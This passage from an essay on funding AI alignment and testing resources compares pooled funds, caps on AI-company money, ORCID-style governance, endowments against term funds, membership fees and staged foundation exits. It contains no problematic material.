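AI companies have already tried pooling money for research. The AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023, combined more than $10 million from the four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum, foundations and Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, which is separate from Meridian Labs, managed it. According to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the forum then began managing the fund itself, which left the fund without an outside manager. A better agreement would have named a backup independent manager from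 the start.

Capping the share of funding that comes from AI companies is a simpler protection. Suppose a testing resource costs $2 million a year and takes no more than 40% of that from AI companies, the limit Oliver Habryka has suggested for Lightcone. Four companies could then pay $200,000 each, and a $200,000 reserve would replace any one of them for a year. The other $1.2 million would have to come from governments and donors. If they gave less, the cap would prevent the maintainers from making up the difference with company money.

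Giving board seats to people who don't pay can protect other users. ORCID pays the travel costs of the two researchers on its board. As further safeguards, nonprofit members have a majority and no member can have more than one director (ORCID, *Board Elections*). According to ORCID (2024), a majority of members would also have to approve any change to researchers' free use, and ORCID never negotiates fees with individual organisations. A testing body could adopt similar rules and require its non-paying directors' approval before withholding a result.

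Even with all these protections, company fees would work better for open testing software than for secret tests, because anyone can inspect open code for favouritism.

### A testing resource that costs $2 million a year

The choice of route depends heavily on how long people will need the resource. To cover the same resource's $2 million a year, a perpetual endowment with a 4% payout would need $50 million, while a ten-year term fund earning 3% after inflation would need $17.1 million. The term fund's assumed return is lower because it has less time to recover from a crash and so would hold safer investments.

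If programmers' pay pushed costs up by 2% a year after inflation, the endowment would have to double to $100 million, while the ten-year fund would need only $18.6 million.

Membership needs less money at the start, but someone has to find the members:

| Yearly fee | Members needed | Income lost if one leaves |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 400 | 0.25% |
| $20,000 | 100 | 1% |
| $100,000 | 20 | 5% |
| $500,000 | 4 | 25% |

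Nearly every university and publisher has some reason to join ORCID, yet it took six years to pass 1,000 members. Alignment research probably has fewer than 400 organisations that would pay for a testing tool. Twenty members paying $100,000 each might be possible if governments and AI companies joined, but most of the companies would be paying for tests of their own models.

If a new kind of AI system will make the resource's tests obsolete in five years, a five-year fund at the same 3% return would need $9.2 million. A ten-year fund would have about that much left when the work ended, and an endowment would still have the whole $50 million. Neither sum is wasted if the agreement specifies where leftover money goes.

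A short life also weakens the case for a broad membership. If the resource charged members $10,000 a year and recruited 40 organisations a year, it would reach the 200 it needed in the fifth year, just as it became obsolete. By then, fees would have brought in $6 million of the $10 million spent, less the cost of recruiting. Selling 20 five-year shares at $500,000 each would cover the full cost more quickly, and nobody would have to renew.

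A donor who doesn't know whether the resource will last five years or ten can put $9.2 million in a five-year fund and keep another $7.9 million invested, which will grow enough to pay for five more years. The two sums add up to the cost of the ten-year fund.

### Leaving in stages

A public successor may want a resource but need years to find the money. For the $2 million resource, a foundation could plan its exit like this:

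1. Before the last grant starts, it moves the code, the web address and the name to an independent nonprofit. The nonprofit publishes the code and whatever data it safely can, and names a recipient for any secret tests.
2. On the first day, the foundation pays $9.2 million into a five-year term fund and $2 million into a reserve. The nonprofit holds both, so a hiring freeze at the successor can't block them.
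3. At the end of the third year, an outside reviewer checks whether the successor has put the staff in its approved budget and whether people actually hold those posts.
4. If so, the successor takes over the salaries in the fourth year. If not, the nonprofit spends the next two years looking for someone else, and can use the reserve to close in an orderly way if it finds nobody.

ORCID is a good example of how to have outside organizations keep copies. A data repository hosts its yearly file of public records, and a French nonprofit archives its code (ORCID, 2025).

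The date of the check matters more than the exact sums. At the end of the third year the fund would still hold about $3.8 million, enough with the reserve for three more years. The NSF needs about a year to make a large award, so the nonprofit would have time for a second attempt. A check in the last few months would come too late to change anything.

The reviewer should count staff already in place rather than promises. OBIS would have failed this test when it had a resolution from governments, and again later when UNESCO's budget included a second permanent post, which nobody has filled. Officials could truthfully have reported progress both times.

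A generous term fund may also encourage the successor to wait, since the resource will keep running for five years without its help. The foundation can reduce that temptation by letting the resource keep the money left over if the successor takes over early. If a government institute took over the salaries in the fourth year, the remaining $3.8 million could pay for new tests that the institute wanted, but if it waited until the sixth year, that money would already be spent.

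### The case for staying

Some foundations should perhaps not leave at all. Funding LessWrong, Inspect Evals and the National Deep Inference Fabric together would take about 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to give away in 2026. A funder of that size saves little by leaving, and the grantee may spend years trying to replace the money.

The field may save nothing when another foundation takes over a $1 million grant. That foundation has $1 million less for other work, and the grantee has spent staff time finding it. Raising money through many small gifts also creates extra work. Hobbhahn gave Lightcone $25,000 but argued that institutions should fund its conference centre instead, partly because of the overhead. Founders Pledge describes two groups that coordinate AI policy organisations. The groups' hosts could not sustain them and handed them to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit,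 which then needed a $301,600 grant from a donor for its coordination work. Such a handoff may improve management, but donors still fund the work.

An exit makes more sense when it brings in money that the field would not otherwise get, as the handover to CGIAR did. It can also protect a resource from one donor's change of mind. Good Ventures' withdrawal from LessWrong was more damaging because it had funded the site for years. A foundation that stays may also gain too much control, because few grantees will argue with a funder that provides most of their income.

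Permanence also carries a risk. Sandberg regretted FHI's closure, but he warns that organisations can lose their mission and become "self-perpetuating users of resources". A foundation that pays for an old test out of habit may be keeping programmers from writing a better one.

The Sloan Foundation avoided most of these problems with the sky survey by paying about a quarter of the cost and reviewing its support before each phase. A foundation could do the same for an alignment resource and also promise two years' notice before it withdraws. Continuing to fund a resource makes sense for small ones with no likely public successor, such as discussion sites, but is harder to justify for testing software that governments already use and could pay for.
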